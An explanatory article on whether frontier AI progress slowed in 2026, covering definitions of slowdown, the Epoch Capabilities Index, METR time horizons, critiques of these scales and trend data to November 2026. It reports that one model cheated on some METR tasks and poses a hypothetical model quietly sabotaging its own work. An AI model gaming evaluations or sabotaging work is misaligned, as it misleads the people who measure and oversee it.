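# Is AI progress slowing in 2026, and what would a slowdown mean for safety timelines?

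## What would count as a slowdown

An AI slowdown is a lasting drop, short of a complete stop, in how fast the most capable AI systems improve. Whether one has begun in 2026 matters for AI safety, the effort to keep such systems from doing serious harm, because many safeguards must be ready before the systems that need them, and slower progress would give researchers longer to prepare. People also say AI is slowing when companies go some months without releasing anything better, or when a new version disappoints them, but neither necessarily gives researchers more time.

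The question concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models that exist at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. Companies build them in stages, and progress at one stage can stall while progress at another speeds up.

### How companies make a frontier model

Developers first pretrain a model to predict a very large amount of text and code, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual score with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The score for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it after seeing the first three words, so a probability of one half gives 0.69 and one quarter gives 1.39. The average over all the tokens of a text the model has not seen is its pretraining loss, and lower is better. Perplexity is the same quantity on another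 scale. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, holds that the other techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, expects companies to pretrain a new largest-ever model from scratch every year or two, as they get more chips, with a jump in performance each time and the older trend in between. If he is right, it is normal for progress to look flat between two such runs.

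The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. A computer can often check the results, for example by testing a program the model has written. RL takes a lot of computation for what the model learns. Wiblin (2026) explains in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that the model has to produce its own practice material, most of it failed attempts, and may find out only whether its final answer was right after hundreds of pages of reasoning. The gains can still be large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o3, which had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from RL, and pretraining loss would not have shown it, because the two models' losses were about the same.

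Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. Before late 2024, most models answered almost immediately. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1, write out long working first. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor expected this to help most with problems that have clear right answers, such as those in mathematics and coding. They pointed out that a model cannot work out the idioms of a rare language by reasoning if they were not in its training data. Longer reasoning also costs money on every question, whereas a company pays for training once. The same model can look better or worse depending on how much computation the tester allows it.

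Months can pass between the end of a model's initial training and its release, while the developer trains it further, tests it for dangerous behaviour and prepares a product. GPT-4 was released in March 2023, and Narayanan and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that its training had ended more than two years earlier, which implies a gap of at least three months. OpenAI presented o3's results in December 2024, according to Wildeford's *GPT-5*, and released the model on 16 April 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. Companies can also make considerable use of a model before anyone outside has access. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Publicly available models therefore lag behind the frontier, and the delay varies.

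### What people mean by "AI is slowing"

Of these meanings, only a lower rate of improvement should be called simply a "slowdown". If a capability score had been rising by twelve points a year and now rises by six, that is a slowdown, even though each new model is still the best so far. The lower rate has to last, so a single release can't establish a slowdown. The claim also needs a baseline, because progress in 2026 could be slower than in 2025 but faster than in 2023. Two people using different baselines could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether progress has slowed.

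A plateau is a slowdown in which frontier capability hardly rises. If gains from pretraining leveled off but reinforcement learning (RL) kept improving models, capability would not have plateaued.

In a release pause, companies release no stronger models to the public, regardless of their internal progress. OpenAI held models back in this way in August 2026. For a few months, outsiders may find it very hard to tell a release pause from a plateau. In August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier seemed "sort of paused", and could only ask whether this was a breather or something more.

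Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast developers advance the frontier so that safeguards can keep up. Under a proposal by Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would commit to not crossing certain limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Pacing that works produces a real slowdown, but unlike one caused by a shortage of chips or ideas, it can be ended by the people who chose it. If chips and methods have accumulated in the meantime (an overhang), capability may then jump.

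Finally, users may notice less difference between one version and the next. This is a poor guide to how much the model has improved, because it depends as much on the users as on the model. Someone who wants help with emails that last year's model already wrote well won't notice an improvement in mathematics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Wiblin quotes, observed that models were becoming impressive as fast as the optimists predicted but useful only as fast as the sceptics predicted. A small improvement can also make a large practical difference. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, were only incrementally better than earlier models, but that this was enough to take them across "an invisible capability line" beyond which much harder coding problems became possible.

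"Slow" can also mean slower than expected. In April 2026 Pachocki called recent progress "surprisingly slow" but also forecast "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. He seems to have meant slow compared with what he thought possible, which could be true at any actual rate of progress, even a rising one.

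The effect of each of these on safety work depends on the safety timeline, which is the time left to get a safeguard ready before the capability that requires it arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company wants a monitor that can catch a model quietly sabotaging its own work. It needs the monitor in place before any model can carry out a five-day project alone. Its best model can manage one-day projects, and that length, which researchers call the time horizon, doubles every four months. Going from one day to five takes a little over two doublings, so the safety timeline is about nine months. A team that needs a year to build the monitor will be about three months late. If progress slows and the doubling time becomes eight months, the safety timeline is nearly nineteen months and the same team finishes more than six months early.

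If AI progress stalled at three-day projects, the deadline for safety work would be suspended for as long as the plateau lasted. Pacing would delay the deadline if the limits applied to development itself. Neither users' boredom nor a release pause alone would change the deadline. During a pause, the company's own staff would still be working with the stronger model.

### From late 2024 to December 2026

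In November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that the language models behind products like ChatGPT appeared to be improving more slowly. Its main example was Orion, OpenAI's next large model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* summarised the report: Orion improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and it did not reliably beat GPT-4 at programming. Reuters and Bloomberg followed, and the three reports together described trouble at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, probably the best-known champion of scaling (making models better by adding data, size and computation), told Reuters that the age of scaling was over and that "everyone is looking for the next thing". Many people concluded that larger pretraining runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains.

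Narayanan and colleagues replied that it was premature to declare the death of model scaling. They had warned against hype about scaling, but they saw very little new information behind the change of mood. Models of GPT-4's class had already used most of the readily available data, so everyone knew that further progress would need new ideas, and nobody had shown that many such ideas had been tried and had failed. They accepted that companies had trained larger models without releasing them, but there are several possible explanations for this. A run may have hit technical trouble, the model may have been too little better than GPT-4 to be worth launching, or the developer may still have been trying to improve it. They also suspected that o1's release had made it convenient for companies to admit to problems with scaling, because they could say that they were simply switching to inference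 compute. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, similarly told Time that every tenfold increase in scale calls for new innovations, but that this does not mean progress as a whole will slow.

Epoch AI later estimated that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, months before the reports, and the faster pace continued as developers turned to reasoning models and RL. Pretraining progress also sped up, though later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The journalists may well have described Orion correctly, but it was a mistake to conclude from a disappointing training run that AI progress as a whole was slowing.

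The next claims of a slowdown came after OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, amid enormous expectations. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, called it a "major letdown" for a huge number of people. He noted that on the betting site Polymarket, OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of the month fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. Days later, Cal Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* took the release as a sign that progress had stalled. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that GPT-5 had also used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, which seemed to confirm that scaling was dead. The counter-argument was that even the richest companies need time to build the data centres for the next big run.

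Much of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from users comparing it with a model only a few months old, because OpenAI had released a string of smaller updates since GPT-4. Epoch AI compared it with GPT-4 instead and found that the time horizon had grown 25-fold, compared with 36-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Both gains fit the long-term trend.

The most useful assessment from that month is probably Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), by the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, because he could check an earlier forecast of his own. He had thought it plausible that a great expansion of RL would make 2025 a year of very fast progress, with models by then completing eight-hour software tasks half the time. Instead, progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. The time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in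 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. That acceleration might have been a one-time bump from o3, with growth since then closer to the historical average.

A forecast can move later without a slowdown, as Greenblatt's did even though the measured rate of progress had gone up. He cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%. He had given real weight to very rapid progress, and the earliest dates became less likely when progress turned out to be brisk but slower than that.

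Opinion changed within months. According to Wiblin, tens of thousands of programmers found in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 could finish substantial projects on its own. By July 2026, he estimated the doubling time at about four months, whereas Greenblatt had expected around 170 days.

An expert panel convened by Stanford University holds that scaling is running short of fresh, high-quality data and that computation for frontier models costs too much, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford AI100 report*. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that AI handles far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trends imply. By contrast, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that frontier models' capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting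 harder to measure. These positions conflict less than they appear to, since the panel is talking about inputs, Naam about usefulness and METR about what models can do under test. As of December 2026, the open questions are how far test results carry over to ordinary work, how long the inputs will last, whether AI's help in building its successors can make up for a shortage, and whether companies will choose to slow down before they are forced to.

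## How AI capability is put on a scale

Saying that AI progress has halved means comparing one gain in capability with an earlier gain. This only makes sense on an interval scale, where equal steps stand for equal amounts of the thing being measured. Celsius is an interval scale because going from 20 to 30 degrees is the same rise in temperature as going from 30 to 40. Exam marks usually aren't, because a weak student may need only an afternoon's revision to gain five marks, while a strong student may need a month's. Most evidence about AI progress starts out as marks of this kind, from benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers give to many models.

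### How saturation imitates a slowdown

Suppose that a model's ability rises by one unit a year and that its benchmark score follows the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the model's ability minus the benchmark's difficulty. The curve is S-shaped, steepest at 50% and almost flat near 0% and 100%. The model scores 50% in the year when its ability equals the difficulty, then 73%, 88% and 95% in the next three years. The yearly gains shrink from 23 points to 15 to 7, so someone watching only the scores would think that progress had slowed to less than a third of its earlier rate, even though ability rose at a constant rate.

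A few years earlier, the same benchmark would have misled people in the opposite direction. Scores would have risen from 5% to 12%, then 27%, then 50%, with larger gains each year.

If the curve is logistic, the formula ln(p/(1 − p)) converts each score p back into ability, so 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% become 0, 1, 2 and 3. In practice, this stops working near the top of the scale. Moving from 98% to 99% represents as much ability as moving from 50% to 67%, but on a hundred-question test it takes only one more correct answer. Many benchmarks also contain faulty questions, so even a perfect model could not reach 100%. Once the best models all score near the top, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer show how far apart they are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that most benchmarks reach this point within years or even months. Researchers then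 write harder benchmarks and have to work out how scores on the new ones compare with scores on the old ones.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues' answer, which Epoch AI now maintains as its capabilities index (ECI), comes from educational testing, where examiners have long needed to compare students who sat different papers. The method is called item response theory. Its basic formula is

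probability correct = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, defined as the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance of success rises around that point. ECI treats a whole benchmark as one question, so the formula gives an expected score.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates discrimination by comparing two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a discrimination of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Rising from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A benchmark like ARC-AGI therefore separates similar models well for a short time and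 then saturates, so progress on it would look sudden if judged by raw scores alone.

Benchmarks can share a scale because some models have taken more than one of them. In an invented example, three tests all have a discrimination of 1, and the difficulty of the easy one is set at 0. Model A scored 73% on the easy test, so its ability is 1. It scored 27% on the medium test, so that test's difficulty is 2. Model B never took the easy test, but it scored 73% on the medium one and 27% on the hard one, which puts B's ability at 3 and the hard test's difficulty at 4. Model C took only the hard test and scored 50%, so its ability is 4, three units above A's, although A and C have no test in common.

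Real scores are noisy, and none of the abilities, difficulties or discriminations is known in advance, so a computer searches for the values that together fit all the results best. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the current index uses 41 benchmarks and includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, where the curves are steep enough to be informative. The fit doesn't use release dates or training computation, so a steady rise in ability over time comes from the benchmark scores.

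The scale's zero and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, whereas the original paper had GPT-5 at 2.65. A model with an ECI of 150 is therefore not 15% more capable than one at 130. But Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a change in the slope of scores over time means faster or slower progress.

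Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of progress, and with realistic noise their method detected it within two or three months. But when they simulated no change, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They didn't simulate slowdowns. A halving would probably take longer to detect than a doubling, because it changes the slope by only half as much.

### The time horizon

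METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, instead of inferring it from the models' own scores. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, nearly all involving software. The shortest take seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster.

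The researchers timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. On the longer tasks, contractors could earn bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another person four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where nobody had produced a usable time, the researchers estimated the length. In the larger suite of 228 tasks that METR adopted in January 2026, 29% of the lengths are expert estimates.

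Each model then attempts each task several times, usually about eight in the original study, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR plots the success rate against the logarithm of the task length and fits a logistic curve:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t)).

This is the item response formula again. The ability is log h, the difficulty is log t, where t is the human time, and β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the model succeeds half the time, so h is the 50% time horizon. For an 80% chance of success, that expression has to equal ln 4, which happens at t = h/4^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found about that ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

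The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works, and models usually finish much sooner than people do. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

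METR also reports an interval for each horizon. It repeatedly draws a random selection from its tasks and attempts, refits the curve each time, and gives the range that holds 95% of the resulting estimates. To estimate a horizon precisely, METR needs both tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. When it measured Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had too few of the second kind. The estimate was about 12 hours, but the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so very few were left to set an upper limit. Random selections that left out the few long tasks it had failed would therefore give much longer horizons than selections that included them.

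Small decisions greatly affect estimates in this region. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical model was strictly better, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the best-fitting curve steeper, so it crossed the 50% line sooner. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon to just over 7 hours. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours.

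A later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was an extreme case in June. It cheated on some tasks, and METR (2026) got a horizon of about 11 hours by counting those attempts as failures, 71 hours by discarding them, and more than 270 hours by counting them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It had warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added tasks in November that would take people far longer. These should restore an upper limit for a while, but it's harder to find people to attempt tasks lasting weeks, so more of the task lengths will probably have to be estimated.

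The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. If the suite contains unusually easy eight-hour tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the error largely cancels when models are compared. ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the human task times in several ways in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on 29 November. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The analysis couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and the doubling time wrong.

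### Lewis's objection

In *General capability* (August 2026), Lewis argues that nobody has an interval scale for AI capability, so claims that progress is "accelerating" or "hitting a wall" are as much about the scale as about the models. Better data would not solve this problem. To measure capability, a score has to accurately reflect some trait, and that trait has to be practically the same thing as capability. A rough match on both counts is enough for ranking. If one student beats another in a maths test, the first is probably better at maths. Measuring how much better requires a much closer match, and scoring 6 out of 10 against 4 out of 10 doesn't make a student 50% better at maths. Pretraining loss has the same problem because its unit is precise, but there is no known way to convert it into capability.

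Lewis says the spacing of ECI scores comes from the assumed curve. The logistic function counts a rise from 27% to 50% as equal to a rise from 88% to 95%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fit about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores against 86.4% for the logistic curve. Lewis gives this little weight because the overall picture hardly changes.

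He is more worried that the tests change along with the models. ECI assumes that every benchmark has the same shape of curve, apart from shifting and stretching. Around the time reasoning models arrived, researchers began publishing many more benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning, which are those models' strengths. He calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards discriminate between models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. Part of the acceleration that ECI shows in 2024 could therefore come from giving "reasoning tests to the reasoning models", as he puts it.

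METR's suite could have a similar seam, because it joins one-step tasks lasting a few seconds to projects with many steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten steps 35% of the time. If it improves to 95% a step, it will complete them 60% of the time. The same small gain in reliability therefore raises the score much more once models reach the longer tasks. If Lewis is right, ECI and the time horizon both show an acceleration in 2024 partly because they share this flaw. He accepts that his evidence is far from conclusive, since a real acceleration could have produced the same data.

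Progress in time horizons can also be measured in either minutes or doublings. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. In minutes, this one update was a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. In doublings, it was about 1.3, compared with more than eight between a one-minute horizon and Opus 4.5. Lewis finds the comparison in minutes absurd. He explains that minutes exaggerate progress because the time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so a problem that takes a hundred times as long need not demand a hundred times the ability.

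Doublings of the time horizon aren't equal steps in capability either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to log time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that the horizons themselves have grown exponentially.

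### Which claims survive a change of axis

The table shows four invented models, released a year apart. The last column assumes that β is 1.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Doublings since the first model | Success rate on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| Second | 2 hours | 1 | 67% |
| Third | 4 hours | 2 | 80% |
| Fourth | 8 hours | 3 | 89% |

The same progress is accelerating when measured in hours, steady when measured in doublings, and slowing when measured in success rates. All three columns are correct, and each can be calculated exactly from either of the others.

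The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on one reasonable scale and larger on two others. By Epoch AI's figures, it was about 10% smaller when the time horizon is measured in doublings. Lewis notes that it was about thirty times as large when the time horizon is measured in minutes rather than doublings, and about twice as large on Ho and colleagues' index. Ho and colleagues suspected that their figures for the older models were unreliable, because few benchmarks covered those models.

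Other claims hold on any scale that keeps the models in the same order, such as that one model is better than another, that this year's best model beats last year's, or that some model first matched GPT-5 in a particular month. A complete halt would also appear on every such scale, but whether capability is "hardly rising" depends on the scale chosen. Speeds can be compared too, if they are measured over the same range of capability. If one company took eight months to get from GPT-4's level to o1's and another took sixteen, the first was twice as fast on any scale. But the frontier passes each level only once, so nobody can compare its speed in 2025 with its speed in 2026 in this way. A longer doubling time might mean that progress has slowed, or that the latest doubling was harder.

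This problem is serious for small slowdowns but less so for big ones. Lewis accepts that people can often put differences in rough order even without a proper scale. Most would agree, for example, that the United States is further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is. Such judgments rule out the most extreme distortions. If the doubling time went from four months to five, a slightly uneven axis could explain it. If it went to twelve months and stayed there, and ECI flattened too, the axis would have to be very uneven at exactly the level that models had just reached. Someone would also need to explain why, as Lewis tries to do for 2024. Tracking the same tasks throughout would help, because it would rule out a change of benchmarks as the cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this with WeirdML and found no acceleration, which is consistent with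 Lewis's account. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, and the benchmark allows just five attempts and no outside tools, which are not conditions that recent training has focused on.

The best reply to Lewis is probably that a scale can be useful for prediction without measuring "true" capability. For a safety team, the date on which models reach some dangerous level matters most, and relabelling the axis changes the forecast of that date but not the date itself. Suppose the horizon was four hours in January and eight hours in May, and the danger begins at 40 hours, a working week. A straight line through the hours puts the date 32 months after May, while continued doubling puts it just over nine months after. Past data can help the team choose between these forecasts. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons from 2019 to early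 2025 much better than a straight line did, so unless the trend has since changed, the team should plan for nine months.

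## What the capability trends show up to November 2026

Growth in time horizons has sped up since METR first plotted the trend. Growth in Epoch AI's index sped up too, and neither measure slowed during 2026. The size of the speed-up is less certain, as is whether it extended much beyond mathematics and programming.

### Epoch AI's test for an acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether the pace of progress had changed on four measures. The first two were ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, which follows a straight line if the horizon doubles at a steady rate. Epoch built the other two using item response theory. One is a mathematics index that runs from competition questions to the much harder FrontierMath, and the other is an index of results on WeirdML.

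They fitted eight curves to each measure. The first was a single straight line, representing constant progress. The "reasoning split" used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, which allowed both a sudden jump and a change in slope. A third was a line that could bend once, at whatever point best fitted the data. The other five curved upwards. The gentlest had a slight logarithmic bend, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which approaches infinity as the date approaches t₀.

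A more flexible curve will nearly always fit the past better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. For ECI, it first fitted all eight curves to the models released by June 2024 and measured how far each curve missed the later models. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves and measuring again after each, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. The main score was the average miss over the six months after each cutoff. Epoch AI chose the six-month period in advance, as a compromise between real forecasting and having enough later models to check against.

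They also had to account for companies now releasing models more often, which can look like faster progress, so they prepared the data in four ways. One gave the frontier a value for every day by drawing lines between successive record-setting models. The main conclusions held in all four.

Progress on ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Across these three measures, separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast as those of non-reasoning models. On WeirdML, however, the single straight line predicted best.

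The "two to three times" estimate is uncertain because several of the upward curves predicted almost as well as the split. Epoch AI kept a curve as a candidate if it beat the best one in at least 5% of trials that left out one model or one stretch of a tenth of the days. Curves that fit past data about equally well can give very different forecasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one index gains 14 points every year, while another has gained 10t + 2t² points after t years. In the first two years they never differ by more than 2 points, which is less than the usual uncertainty in a single model's ECI. After four years they have gained 56 and 72 points, a gap of more than a year's progress at the steady rate. The estimate also depends on the method. When Epoch AI had earlier looked for a single break in each trend, it found that ECI's growth rate rose by 90%, but the time horizon's rose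 by only 40%.

The study was also much better suited to detecting an acceleration than a slowdown. Only two of its eight curves, the reasoning split and the bending line, could have represented slower progress, and none of the eight levels off. The study is therefore good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, but poor evidence about whether a plateau was coming.

Detecting a change in the trend requires benchmarks that could distinguish between models in 2023 and still can in 2026. Epoch AI found few of these, so its measures lean towards mathematics and programming. Both areas suit reinforcement learning because answers are easy to check, and companies have deliberately worked on both. The benchmarks best able to reveal a trend therefore come from the areas where recent training was likely to help most, and progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

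### The capabilities index in 2026

Epoch AI later updated the ECI trend with data from 1 September 2026. Record scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year among non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The trend line for reasoning models covers 13 record-setters, and the furthest from it, GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, was just over 2 points below.

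The table compares some of these scores with the line. The line's data end in June 2026, so the last row uses Epoch AI's extension of it.

| Model | Release date | ECI | Trend line on that date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
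| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 | +6.1 |

No model in the September data beat Claude Fable 5 on the index, though it was by then twelve weeks old. The trend line had meanwhile risen to about 165, leaving the best public model roughly ten weeks behind the trend. This summer gap could have looked like the start of a plateau, but an earlier one was longer. After o1 came out in December 2024, 104 days passed before Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set the next record, and the trend then continued as before.

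The scores rose sharply in the autumn. According to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 169 before Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174. Within about a week, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2. Globaia, a website that charts the index, also lists 174 as the highest score and counts 12 times since GPT-4 that the record passed from one company to another.

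A score of 174 is about 6 points above the extended line, or five months of progress at the usual rate. The line would not reach that level until April 2027. Epoch AI gives a range that should contain 90% of new records if the trend continues, and the top of that range was 173.9 on the day Claude Fable 5.2 was released. On the old trend, a score this high had about a one-in-twenty chance.

One high score is still weak evidence that the trend has changed. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, raised a similar question in spring 2026. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* noted that outsiders' estimates put the model on trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), while Anthropic's own version of the index showed about six months of progress in two. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large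 increase in training compute, and suggested checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above the ECI trend. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 set records that spring and early summer, but they were less than 2 points above the trend, so his caution was justified.

The case for an acceleration is somewhat stronger this time, because two companies reached about the same score within days of each other. A lucky result for one model can't explain that, but a change in the index could. Epoch AI refits the scores as it adds benchmarks, which can stretch or compress the part of the scale above GPT-5's fixed 150. To account for the whole 6 points, the new benchmarks would have had to stretch that part by about a third, which seems a lot. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also concluded, with wide uncertainty, that capabilities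 were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

It is much easier to rule out a large slowdown in 2026 than to confirm an acceleration. If progress had halved to 7 points a year in January, the record would have been about 162 in early November, but Claude Fable 5 had already passed that score in June.

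### The doubling time of the time horizon

Kwa and colleagues reported in March 2025 that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown a little more than threefold a year. Growth seemed to have sped up since 2024, but the evidence came from only a handful of models. By August 2025, Redwood Research put that year's doubling time at about four and a half months. METR's later data support a doubling time of about four months since 2024, which is equivalent to eightfold growth a year.

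In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The estimates changed somewhat, mostly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. The larger task set also made them more precise, lowering the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

The speed of the change surprised people who followed these measurements closely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her January forecast of the longest horizon at the end of 2026. When she made it, the best model could do five-hour tasks about half the time, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours by December. She allowed for some acceleration and predicted 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's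 horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra, who had joined METR by then, didn't take the exact number literally but considered her forecast much too conservative.

That estimate may have slightly overstated the pace. Todd observed that Opus 4.6 was a little above the trend line at 50% reliability, well within the margin of error, and on the line or slightly below it at 80%. But even steady doubling every four months would have taken the horizon from 12 hours in February to about 68 hours by December, more than twice the length of METR's longest task. METR could not have used those tasks to tell whether growth was continuing or slowing.

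Kinniment and colleagues extended the measurements in their report of 20 November and put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The new suite has much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America, the exponential trend continues for some capabilities, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding. The 10% difference between 3.6 and four months is probably too small to count as a further acceleration, since ErnestScribbler's variations moved the doubling time by almost as much.

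ErnestScribbler also found that counting people's failed attempts would lengthen the models' horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly change the doubling time. An error distorts the doubling time more when it affects recent models more than old ones. In March 2026, METR corrected such an error in how it fitted its curves. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. With a doubling time of four months, a 20% cut equals about five or six weeks of progress. Over two years of growth, that would lengthen the doubling time by only about 5%, so it can't explain a change from seven months to four.

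The uneven difficulty of METR's tasks may explain some of the speed-up in 2024. Nguyen and Fithian found that the tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes. They put GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes, and by early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 59 minutes. Frontier models therefore crossed most of this range in two years, and their horizons could have grown quickly without an equally large gain in ability. This doesn't explain the continued fast doubling in 2025 and 2026, because the leading models were by then well past 30 minutes, where difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of task length.

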